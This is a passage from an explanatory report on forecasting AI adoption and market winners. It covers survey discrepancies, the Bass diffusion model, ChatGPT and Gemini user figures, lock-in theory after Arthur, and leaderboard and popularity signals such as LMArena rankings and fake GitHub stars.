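The evidence supports both effects, under different conditions. Success should be easier to predict when capable agents compare products on price and ratings and can't see a running count, and should depend more on early choices when weaker agents face many similar products and a visible ranking. In either case, the forecaster needs the version of the model that shoppers will use and some idea of what they will tell it. In Cherep and colleagues' experiment, one sentence saying the user didn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of the persuasive messages.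 Real shoppers' instructions will vary, so their agents' choices should be less alike than those of agents with a generic prompt. Hashemi and colleagues tested only one model at a time, while a real market would mix several models with people.

A forecaster with access to the model could simulate the whole market thousands of times and learn each product's chance of winning. The simulations still wouldn't identify the winner before release in markets where the first 30 choices decide the result. A seller could use the same simulations to work out how many early purchases would make its own product win.

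## Can the spread of AI be forecast?

The size of a market can be predictable even when its winner depends on the first 30 choices. In the Pólya urn, a thousand visitors make a thousand downloads whichever song ends up ahead. Forecasters might therefore have more success predicting how many people will use AI than predicting whose product they will choose. But adoption can mean several things, and the figures for them differ widely.

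### Four meanings of adoption

A forecaster could count the people who have ever tried AI, the people who use it regularly, or the firms that report using it. They could also measure the share of work done with AI, which can be small even where nearly everyone uses it a little.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025: the Census Bureau's survey of firms, a survey of individuals, and the Atlanta Fed's survey of senior executives. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) covers workers in South Korea, and *Firm Data on AI* (2026) covers nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

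| Quantity | Who | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Have ever used generative AI | Korean workers | 63.5% |
| Use generative AI for work | American workers | 41% |
| Used it for work at least once in the past week | American workers | 35% |
| Used it for work every day in the past week | American workers | 12% |
| Firms that use AI | American firms | 18% |
| People whose employer uses AI | American workforce, estimated from executives' answers | 78% |
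| Time spent using AI | Executives in four countries | 1.5 hours a week |

An hour and a half is about 4% of a 40-hour week. This is only a rough guide to the share of work done with AI, because an agent can spend an hour on a request that took a minute to type.

The gap between 18% and 78% comes partly from counting firms in one case and workers in the other. Suppose one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each don't. Then 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the workers work for one that does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers.

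Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the main reason the surveys disagree, but they seem to explain less than a quarter of this particular gap. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed the Census Bureau's data for November 2025 to January 2026 and found that weighting the answers by employment raised the figure only from 18% to 32%. Most of the remaining 46 points must come from the wording of the questions and from who answered them. Allen notes that senior executives may now feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

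The wording of a survey question can by itself greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, reports that the share of firms using AI by that definition rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", and reported use almost doubled. It rose from roughly 23% to 33% in professional services. The proportional increase was larger in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%, presumably because many manufacturers used AI in the office and not on the production line.

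The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026 under the new wording. A 2023 prediction that "half of American business" would be using AI by the end of 2025 was therefore badly wrong by the Census figure but right by the executives' figure.

### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the best-known model of how a new product spreads in 1969. It ignores competing brands and predicts only the total:

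new adopters per period = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted so far, and m is the number who ever will. Each of the remaining m − N people adopts in the next period with probability p + qN/m. The first term, p, represents independent adoption, which would happen even if nobody else had taken up the product. The second term, qN/m, represents imitation, which grows as more of the eventual market adopts, and q sets its strength.

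The table gives the total number of adopters, in millions, in two markets. In the small one, m is 100 million, p is 0.01 and q is 0.5. In the large one, m is 1,000 million, p is 0.001 and q is 0.461.

| Period | Small market | Large market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| 8 | 37.7 | 41.8 |
| 10 | 63.1 | 88.7 |
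| 15 | 97.6 | 437 |
| Eventually | 100 | 1,000 |

For six periods the two markets never differ by more than about 2%, which is too little for most surveys to detect, but one ends up ten times the size of the other.

Multiplying out the formula shows why the early figures reveal so little:

new adopters = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

The first term is 1 million in both markets, and the second is nearly the same. Only the last term clearly distinguishes the two markets, and it stays small until much of the market has adopted. In the sixth period it removes 0.8 million new adopters from the small market and 0.07 million from the large one, but slightly weaker imitation in the large market offsets this difference. New adopters per period peak when just under half of the eventual market has adopted, which happens in period 10 in the small market. A forecast of the final total made well before the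 peak is mostly a guess about m.

Forecasts for the middle of the curve are also sensitive to timing. If the small market had started one period later, it would have had 50 million adopters in period 10 instead of 63 million. By period 15, the same delay would make a difference of only about 2 million adopters.

In the formula, m is fixed and nobody gives the product up. Neither assumption fits AI very well, because a cheaper or more capable model can attract people who would never have used the old one, and many people try a chatbot once and don't return.

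### ChatGPT's weekly users as a test

OpenAI has published user figures often enough to test these ideas. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a speech that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Willison's (2025) live notes, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. The other figures come from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*, The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

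| Date | Weekly users | Average monthly gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | – |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | – |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 48 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | about 20 million |
| Late July 2026 | almost 1 billion | about 20 million |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 100 million |

Simple extrapolation would have overestimated ChatGPT's growth. The number of users doubled from 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million in October. Another doubling in the next eight months would have given 1.6 billion in June 2026, but the actual number was still below 1 billion. A more cautious forecaster who assumed in October 2025 that ChatGPT would keep adding 48 million users a month would have expected it to reach 1 billion in early February 2026, almost six months too soon.

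Slowing growth is evidence of a ceiling on the number of users only if nothing later raises that ceiling. By late July 2026, ChatGPT's growth had clearly slowed, from 48 million users a month when it had about 650 million to 21 million a month when it had about 900 million. Fitting the Bass formula to those two rates gives an eventual market of between 1.0 and 1.1 billion users, depending on how much of the growth one attributes to imitation. Two months later, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion.

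Part of that jump may come from counting users of all OpenAI's products, not just ChatGPT. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users* notes that the figure announced on July 31 included products such as the coding tool Codex, and the September figure was for "our collective 1.2B weekly users". But ChatGPT did exceed the ceiling on its own. In December OpenAI put the chatbot's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg.

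None of these numbers is an exact count of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explains that OpenAI has counted accounts for people who log in and browser cookies for people who don't, so one person with two devices can be counted twice. It isn't clear when OpenAI began including people who don't log in. If it did so partway through the series, growth before and after the change isn't comparable. The series also covers only ChatGPT, so someone who switches to a rival drops out of it while still using AI.

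### How past forecasts turned out

The longest record of scored forecasts comes from firms predicting their own behaviour. The Census Bureau asks them whether they use AI now and whether they expect to in six months. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared expected and actual use from 2023 to 2026. Firms first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate.

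| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the share of American firms using AI, six months from the third quarter of 2023 | over 25% | 14% |
| Share of firms using AI by mid-2025, forecast at the start of the year | about 9% | about the same |
| Share of firms using AI in the second quarter of 2026, forecast in the fourth quarter of 2025 | over 20% | just over 21% |
| ChatGPT's weekly users at the end of 2025 (OpenAI's target) | 1 billion | 800 to 900 million |

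The 2023 and 2026 figures come from the news site TechInformed's summary of the study, and the 2025 figure comes from Allen. On average, the firms' forecasts came within two percentage points of the result, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. But fewer than 10% of firms used AI by the Bureau's definition for most of the period, so an error of two points could be a fifth of the true figure or more.

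A fairer comparison is with a forecast of no change. In 2023 that forecast would have missed the growth by 14 percentage points, and the firms missed it by at least 11, so their forecast was of little use. In late 2025, when about 18% of firms used AI, a forecast of no change would have been off by about three points, and the firms were off by about one. Highfill and Samuels think the firms may be learning to judge where AI is useful to them, but want a longer series of data before calling it a trend. Accuracy also varied greatly between industries, and even in the latest round, finance and professional services firms underestimated how much their use of AI would grow.

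A firm predicting its own AI use six months ahead has a shorter period to forecast than an analyst predicting the same total three years ahead. Unlike the analyst, the firm also knows its budget and may already have signed the contract.

OpenAI missed its target for ChatGPT by 10% to 20% at the end of 2025 and reached a billion users about seven months late. A company may set a target high to motivate its staff or impress investors, so a target isn't a neutral forecast. But OpenAI was also too optimistic about growth rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* reports that in early 2026 Altman told employees ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. Five more months at that rate would have taken it from 900 million users in February to about 1.45 billion in July.

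### When accidents average out

There is a good argument that the total number of people who adopt AI should still be easier to forecast than which products will win. Whether one person tries AI this month may depend on a friend's passing remark, but across millions of people such accidents cancel out. If each of 100 people has a 40% chance of adopting AI, the share who do will typically differ from 40% by 4.9 percentage points. With a million people, the typical difference is 0.05 points.

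The Music Lab experiment offers some support, because the two worlds with upside-down charts ended with total downloads less than 2% apart. But both totals were far below the total in the world with the true chart. An influence that affects everybody at once doesn't average out, however many people there are.

The size of this effect depends on the correlation between any two people's decisions, r. If each of n people adopts with probability a, the variance of the share who adopt is

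a(1 − a) × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. With a = 0.4 and a correlation of only 0.01, the typical error never falls below 4.9 percentage points, even in a population of a billion. That is about the same as the typical error for 100 people who decide independently.

Employers are an obvious source of correlation in workers' use of AI. In spring 2026 Microsoft told most of its engineers that their licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would end in about a month and that they should move to GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar tool. That decision moved people between products without changing the total number of users, but a company could as easily withdraw such tools altogether or give them to everyone. More than half of American workers are at firms of 250 people or more, so there are far fewer independent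 decisions than workers.

Other shared shocks come from the AI companies. In early 2026, Codex grew roughly 50% in a week, according to Altman, just after OpenAI released a more capable model for it. OpenAI announced price cuts in July 2026 to widen adoption, and the jump to 1.2 billion users followed within two months, though the timing alone doesn't prove that lower prices caused it. In the Bass model, changes like these alter p, q or m, and future changes can't be estimated from earlier sales.

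A scandal may affect total AI use less than it affects the company involved. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* that some consumers boycotted ChatGPT in early 2026 over OpenAI's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Anyone who moved to a rival chatbot was still using AI.

### Do people adopt AI because others do?

Imitation also makes decisions depend on one another, and several studies have tried to measure it. The largest study of firms is *Innovation without borders?*, an experiment that Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran with 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries in late 2025. They asked each firm what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Most guessed too low, by 14 percentage points on average for their own country. The researchers then gave half of the firms the true figures.

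The firms that learned the truth planned to put 10.1% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.3% for the others. The researchers estimate that for each additional percentage point of domestic competitors a firm expected to invest in AI, it raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign firms made no detectable difference.

The 0.57 can't be applied repeatedly to estimate how one firm's investment prompts another's, and so on, because it relates two different quantities, a share of firms and a share of a budget. The experiment also measured plans rather than actual investment. An earlier experiment by Cullen and others on Italian firms found that similar information increased planned use of robots but had no significant effect on AI, although it could have missed a modest effect. The evidence that firms copy one another's use of AI is therefore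 suggestive but not yet consistent.

If firms do respond mainly to other firms in their own country, AI adoption in Europe is a set of partly separate national processes. The share of firms that had invested in AI by June 2025 ranged from 20% in Greece to 48% in Austria, and Baumann and colleagues expect such gaps to be self-sustaining. Some chance differences between countries would cancel out in the European total, but twelve countries are too few for this to have much effect.

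The most detailed evidence on adoption by individuals comes from Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used company records to see which engineers first tried Copilot CLI between January and April 2026, and which of them kept using it.

| Colleagues who had used the tool in the past two weeks | Change in odds of trying it | Change in odds of keeping it |
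|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of those under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| The engineer's own manager | +82% | +22% |

If an engineer with no such colleagues had a 2% chance of trying the tool in a given week, the increase in the first row would bring that to about 6%. These are correlations. The researchers controlled for the week and the division, but a group may still take up a tool together because it suits their work or because someone organised a training day. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) has the same problem. It finds that groups of students who use AI more also think more of their peers use it, which could be a cause or a result of their own use.

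Colleagues' behaviour was more closely linked to trying the tool than to keeping it. Similarly, the download counts in Music Lab affected which songs people played but not which they kept after listening. Engineers who had used Copilot, an earlier AI tool, in their code editor on more than 60 days had 83% higher odds of trying the new tool than those who had never used Copilot there, but somewhat lower odds of continuing to use the new tool. A forecast of how many people will try AI can therefore be a poor guide to how many will use it regularly.

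An experiment with parents separates imitation from other causes more clearly. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a $60, three-month AI subscription for their child's education if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Parents could receive the subscription or money depending on their answers. Their offers rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers, and by more than 60% between the lowest and highest scenarios. Each parent answered for all four scenarios, which may have drawn attention to the differences and exaggerated the effect.

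The parents were afraid of their children falling behind. They didn't seem to take other people's use as a sign that AI was good, since their opinion of its quality hardly changed with the scenario. Some of them also read about a study in which students' quantitative reasoning scores fell by nearly 20% after they had relied on AI. This made them much more pessimistic about AI's effects. They still offered just as much for the subscription, but 57% of them would have preferred a world in which no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

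Demand for AI can thus keep growing among people who would welcome a ban on it. If schools or governments imposed one, use would drop suddenly, and a forecaster who had watched only adoption figures would have had no warning.

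## Can anyone forecast which AI products will win?

If people gain from using what others use, the product that gets ahead early may keep attracting new users until its rivals can't catch up. The economist W. Brian Arthur published the best-known model of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

### How the order of arrival picks a winner

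In Arthur's model, technologies A and B both improve as more people use them. Half of all adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each takes whichever is worth more to them at that moment. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives payoffs that follow this pattern:

| Adopter | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + (users of A) / 10 | 8 + (users of B) / 10 |
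| Prefers B | 8 + (users of A) / 10 | 10 + (users of B) / 10 |

At first everyone picks their own favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. If 80 people have chosen A and 59 have chosen B, the next person who prefers B would get 8 + 8 = 16 from A but only 10 + 5.9 = 15.9 from B, so they choose A. From then on both types choose A, and its lead can only grow. This lock-in begins once either technology leads by more than 20.

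A forecaster who knew every number in the table, but not the order of arrival, could say for certain that one technology would take the whole market. Before anyone had adopted, though, the forecaster could give each only a 50% chance. The contest lasts for about 440 adopters on average, and until it ends

chance that A wins = 1/2 + (A's lead) / 42

A lead of 10 therefore raises A's chance to 74%. If B's supporters preferred B by 4 points instead of 2, A would need a lead of 41 to win them over, while B would still need only 21, so A's chance at the start would fall to 34%.

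Once A has won, a small subsidy for B soon stops working. When A leads by 21 adopters, a subsidy of just over 0.1 points would bring B's supporters back, but a hundred adopters later it would take more than 10 points.

Neither technology is better for everyone in this example. Arthur gives another in which all adopters value the technologies the same way. A is worth 10 points plus 0.1 for each earlier user, and B is worth 4 points plus 0.3 for each earlier user. The first person chooses A because 10 is more than 4, and each new user of A gives the next person more reason to choose it. Anyone who knew the payoffs could predict that everyone would choose A. The outcome is still a bad one, because after 90 people have chosen A it is worth 19 points, and B would have been worth 31 if they had chosen it instead.

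### Do markets get stuck with worse technologies?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that someone could make money by preventing people from settling on the worse product. Suppose a company owns B, the better product in the long run, and payoffs rise with each group of ten adopters. The first ten adopters get 4 from B and the next ten get 7, when they could have had 10 from A. Paying them the difference costs the company 60 + 30 = 90. The third group gets 10, so it needs no payment. The remaining 70 of the first hundred adopters get between 13 and 31 each, and the company could charge them up to 840 for the improvement over A. A company that foresees this has a strong incentive to pay the 90.

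Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early events can have lasting effects, and that people often regret a choice once they know more. But they doubt that markets stay with a worse technology when people know of a better one and could feasibly switch, and they found no convincing example of this happening.

The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had it, that offices bought it because typists knew it, and that this loop shut out the superior Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for Dvorak's great superiority came from dubious experiments. According to Puffert, the studies they prefer found an advantage of 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Neither gain seems large enough to cover the cost of retraining.

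Sony's Betamax video recorder is a better-documented flop, and Sony and RCA, another electronics company, made opposite predictions about it in advance. Sony thought buyers would want a cassette the size of a paperback, which at first held one hour of tape. RCA had said publicly that a home recorder needed two hours to succeed. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling a four-hour machine in the rival VHS format, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. By 1983 Betamax's share of the world market was down to 12%.

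RCA's prediction about a feature of the product was right, but popularity also had an effect. Puffert describes research by Michael Cusumano and others which found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it. Later, rental shops stocked more films for the more common machine. This feedback helped drive Betamax from the market, but it hadn't protected Betamax's early lead.

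Defenders of Arthur's model reply that people usually can't foresee the payoffs. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, said that the model applies when expectations rest on limited information. This matters more to a forecaster than whether the market made an avoidable mistake, which matters to a government deciding whether to step in. If nobody could have foreseen the winner, it was equally hard to forecast whether it was the best product or not.

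British coal wagons are one strong case of costly persistence. The railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert summarises, estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most had been replaced. Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy fails in this situation because no single owner can collect the gain. The wagons were modernised only after the government nationalised both industries.

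Evidence from more recent technology mostly favours quality. Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009), in *Does Quality Win?*, studied 19 categories of high-tech products. The market leader changed often, usually soon after another brand had become the best, and the first brand to enter didn't generally dominate. Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, found this evidence compelling for software, despite the paper's title. Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, extended the research to American video games and argued that the balance between quality and popularity depends on where a generation of products is in its life cycle.

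Even the examples on the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page fit poorly with the idea that an early lead is safe. The page mentions Facebook against Myspace, and Google against Yahoo and AltaVista, and in both contests the winner started later.

### Do AI products fit the model?

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) sets out the assumptions behind an early version of the model. Adopters never switch technologies, they keep the version they first chose, and nobody owns either technology or can change its price. The benefit of extra users also has to keep growing. If it stopped at 1 point in the first example, it could never outweigh a natural preference of 2 points, and the two technologies would share the market.

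Chatbots meet these conditions poorly. People with the same kind of video recorder could swap tapes, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gains little from strangers using the same chatbot. Any gain comes through the company, which can learn from users' conversations and spend their fees on better models. *Concentrating Intelligence* argues that economies of scale like these may concentrate the market in future, although it describes present competition as fierce. A company can also pay for computing power with money from another business, as Google can with its advertising revenue.

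An assistant that remembers a year of someone's conversations is harder for that person to leave, but that memory gives new users no reason to choose it. Habit has the same effect, and MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026) reports that many consumers have settled into routines with a preferred chatbot. A leading company can therefore keep most of its existing users and still lose new users to a rival.

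Something similar seems to have happened among business customers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. Yet between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models rose from 12% to 40%, and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. The paper attributes this shift to companies often adding a provider but rarely replacing one. Total spending was also growing, so new money could go to Anthropic without anyone leaving OpenAI.

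Individual applications use a narrower range of models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, used two or more models in the latest month of data. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, likewise found that more firms were using several models but that most firms did most of their work with one. They think firms are trying out alternatives rather than permanently relying on several models. A bank could still use one company's model for customer service and another's for programming, so that each application uses one model but the bank uses two.

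Some coding agents are harder to switch away from than others. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) on OpenRouter, reports that small changes in a model's quality or speed can shift models' shares of programming work from week to week. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily. A team that has written instructions for its agent and connected it to internal tools has more work to redo if it switches.

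Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come closest to Arthur's assumptions. Users can keep the version they chose, and its maker can't raise the price of a copy they already have. Programmers who publish tools and modified versions for a popular model also make it more useful to the next user. But much of the same software can run rival models, which makes switching easier.

AI companies also pay for early users, as Liebowitz and Margolis expected owners to do. *State of AI* found that people used xAI's models almost entirely for programming until late November 2025, when other uses suddenly grew. The growth coincided with some consumer apps offering an xAI model for free.

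### Gemini's growth against ChatGPT's lead

If ChatGPT's early lead had locked in the market, it should have gained share in 2026, or at least kept it. The research company Comscore estimated how Americans divided their prompts among seven assistants. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, gives these figures:

| Assistant | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini | 17% | 30% |
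| Claude | 2% | 11% |

Comscore didn't publish its panel size or margin of error, but the research firm Sensor Tower also put ChatGPT's share below 50% in the first half of the year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*. ChatGPT still grew, from 59 million to 99 million visitors in a year by Comscore's count, but its rivals grew faster.

Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 to 950 million in July 2026 and over a billion by August, according to Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, and Hürriyet Daily News. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's weekly ones, because many people use an app once a month but not every week.

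Gemini's growth is good evidence against lock-in, but it doesn't show that the best model wins. By the time Gemini passed a billion users, Google had missed its June date for a new flagship model, and rivals had released several that people considered more powerful. Hürriyet Daily News describes Google's existing audience as its main asset, since the company can put Gemini into Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube. That gives Gemini exposure, which affected what people tried in Music Lab. The user figures alone can't show how many of the extra 350 million people would have sought Gemini out without that exposure.

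Capability rankings changed much faster than use. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis on October 28, 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first by mid-November. At first, only a group of trusted cybersecurity specialists could use Carbon, so it can't have owed its rank to popularity or brought Google many users. By then, free users of the Gemini app had lost access to all but the lightest model, Rijo reports. Most people choosing an assistant are therefore not choosing the top-ranked model.

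### DeepSeek, Llama 4 and misleading signs of popularity

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, with open weights, on January 20, 2025. A week later, the company's free app led Apple's American download chart, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value in a day. R1 had already been public for a week, so the sudden fall suggests that few investors had foreseen how much attention it would get, although they were mostly reassessing the demand for chips rather than forecasting app downloads.

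The download chart did not predict lasting dominance either. DeepSeek's models were very popular on OpenRouter, often mainly for role-play and casual chat, but *State of AI* found that DeepSeek had difficulty building a stable group of users. Some people left and came back. Among those who started using R1 in April 2025, for example, the share who were active rose again around the third month. The study suggests that they had tried other models and found that DeepSeek suited them better. Price changes could produce the same pattern.

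Other models kept some of their early users for longer. About 40% of the people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month, a far higher share than among later starters. *State of AI* attributes this to users building their systems around the first model that solved a problem they had. This kind of lock-in would not depend on what other customers chose. The researchers identified these loyal groups by looking back at who had stayed, so forecasters can't yet use the idea to predict which new models will have them. Many developers also use OpenRouter for only part of their work, and someone who began buying directly from Anthropic would count as having left.

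Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did badly by this measure, as none of its monthly groups of new users stayed in large numbers. It had looked very popular before release, and at its launch in April 2025 Meta advertised its second place on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

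Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. The best of so many scores is likely to be too high even if every vote is honest, as it would be if a studio tested many versions of a film.

Other counts are easier to fake. Programmers bookmark projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with stars, which investors and other programmers read as a sign of popularity. Hao He and colleagues identified about six million suspected fake stars. They found that fake stars helped a project attract real ones for less than two months and harmed it afterwards, which resembles the self-correction in van de Rijt's experiments. Download counts can mislead even without fraud, because a server may download the same model every time it restarts.

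It is hard to tell how many people adopt a model because of its ranking. Good models tend to rank highly and would attract users anyway, so a rise in use after a high score is weak evidence that the ranking caused it. A service that lists many models could measure the effect by showing the rankings to a random group of customers and hiding them from others.

### How far ahead can anyone name the leader?

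One way to judge how predictable this market is would be to ask how well someone would have done by always forecasting no change.

| Forecast | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT will get the most American prompts | January to June 2026 | Right |
| ChatGPT will keep its 70% share of them | January to June 2026 | 20 percentage points too high |
| Claude will keep its nearly 40 million desktop conversations | April to June 2026 | About 80% too high |
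| OpenAI will get the most business spending on language models | 2023 to 2025 | Wrong, Anthropic did |
| Gemini 4 Carbon will stay first on Artificial Analysis's index | Late October to mid-November 2026 | Wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 replaced it |

These cases aren't a random sample, since journalists write more about changes than about a leader keeping its place. But they suggest that the most used assistant is fairly easy to predict a few months ahead, because a large lead takes time to lose. The size of the lead is much harder to forecast. Extrapolating a trend can do even worse than assuming no change. Claude had 1.1 million desktop conversations in October 2025 and almost 40 million the following April, but only 22.3 million in June.

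Even the leader is hard to predict two years ahead, and forecasters may not consider a newcomer like DeepSeek at all. Forecasts that don't name a winner are safer. Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among the leading models and their makers, and in a later version of their paper they estimate that the price of a given level of capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. A company signing a three-year contract could reasonably expect a better or cheaper model to appear before the contract ends, without knowing who will make it.

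This could change if an AI product's usefulness came to depend more on how many other people used it. For example, if people's agents could make bookings or negotiate only with agents from the same company, each new customer would make that company's agent more useful to the next, as in Arthur's model. An early lead would then matter much more, and forecasters would have reason to watch it closely.
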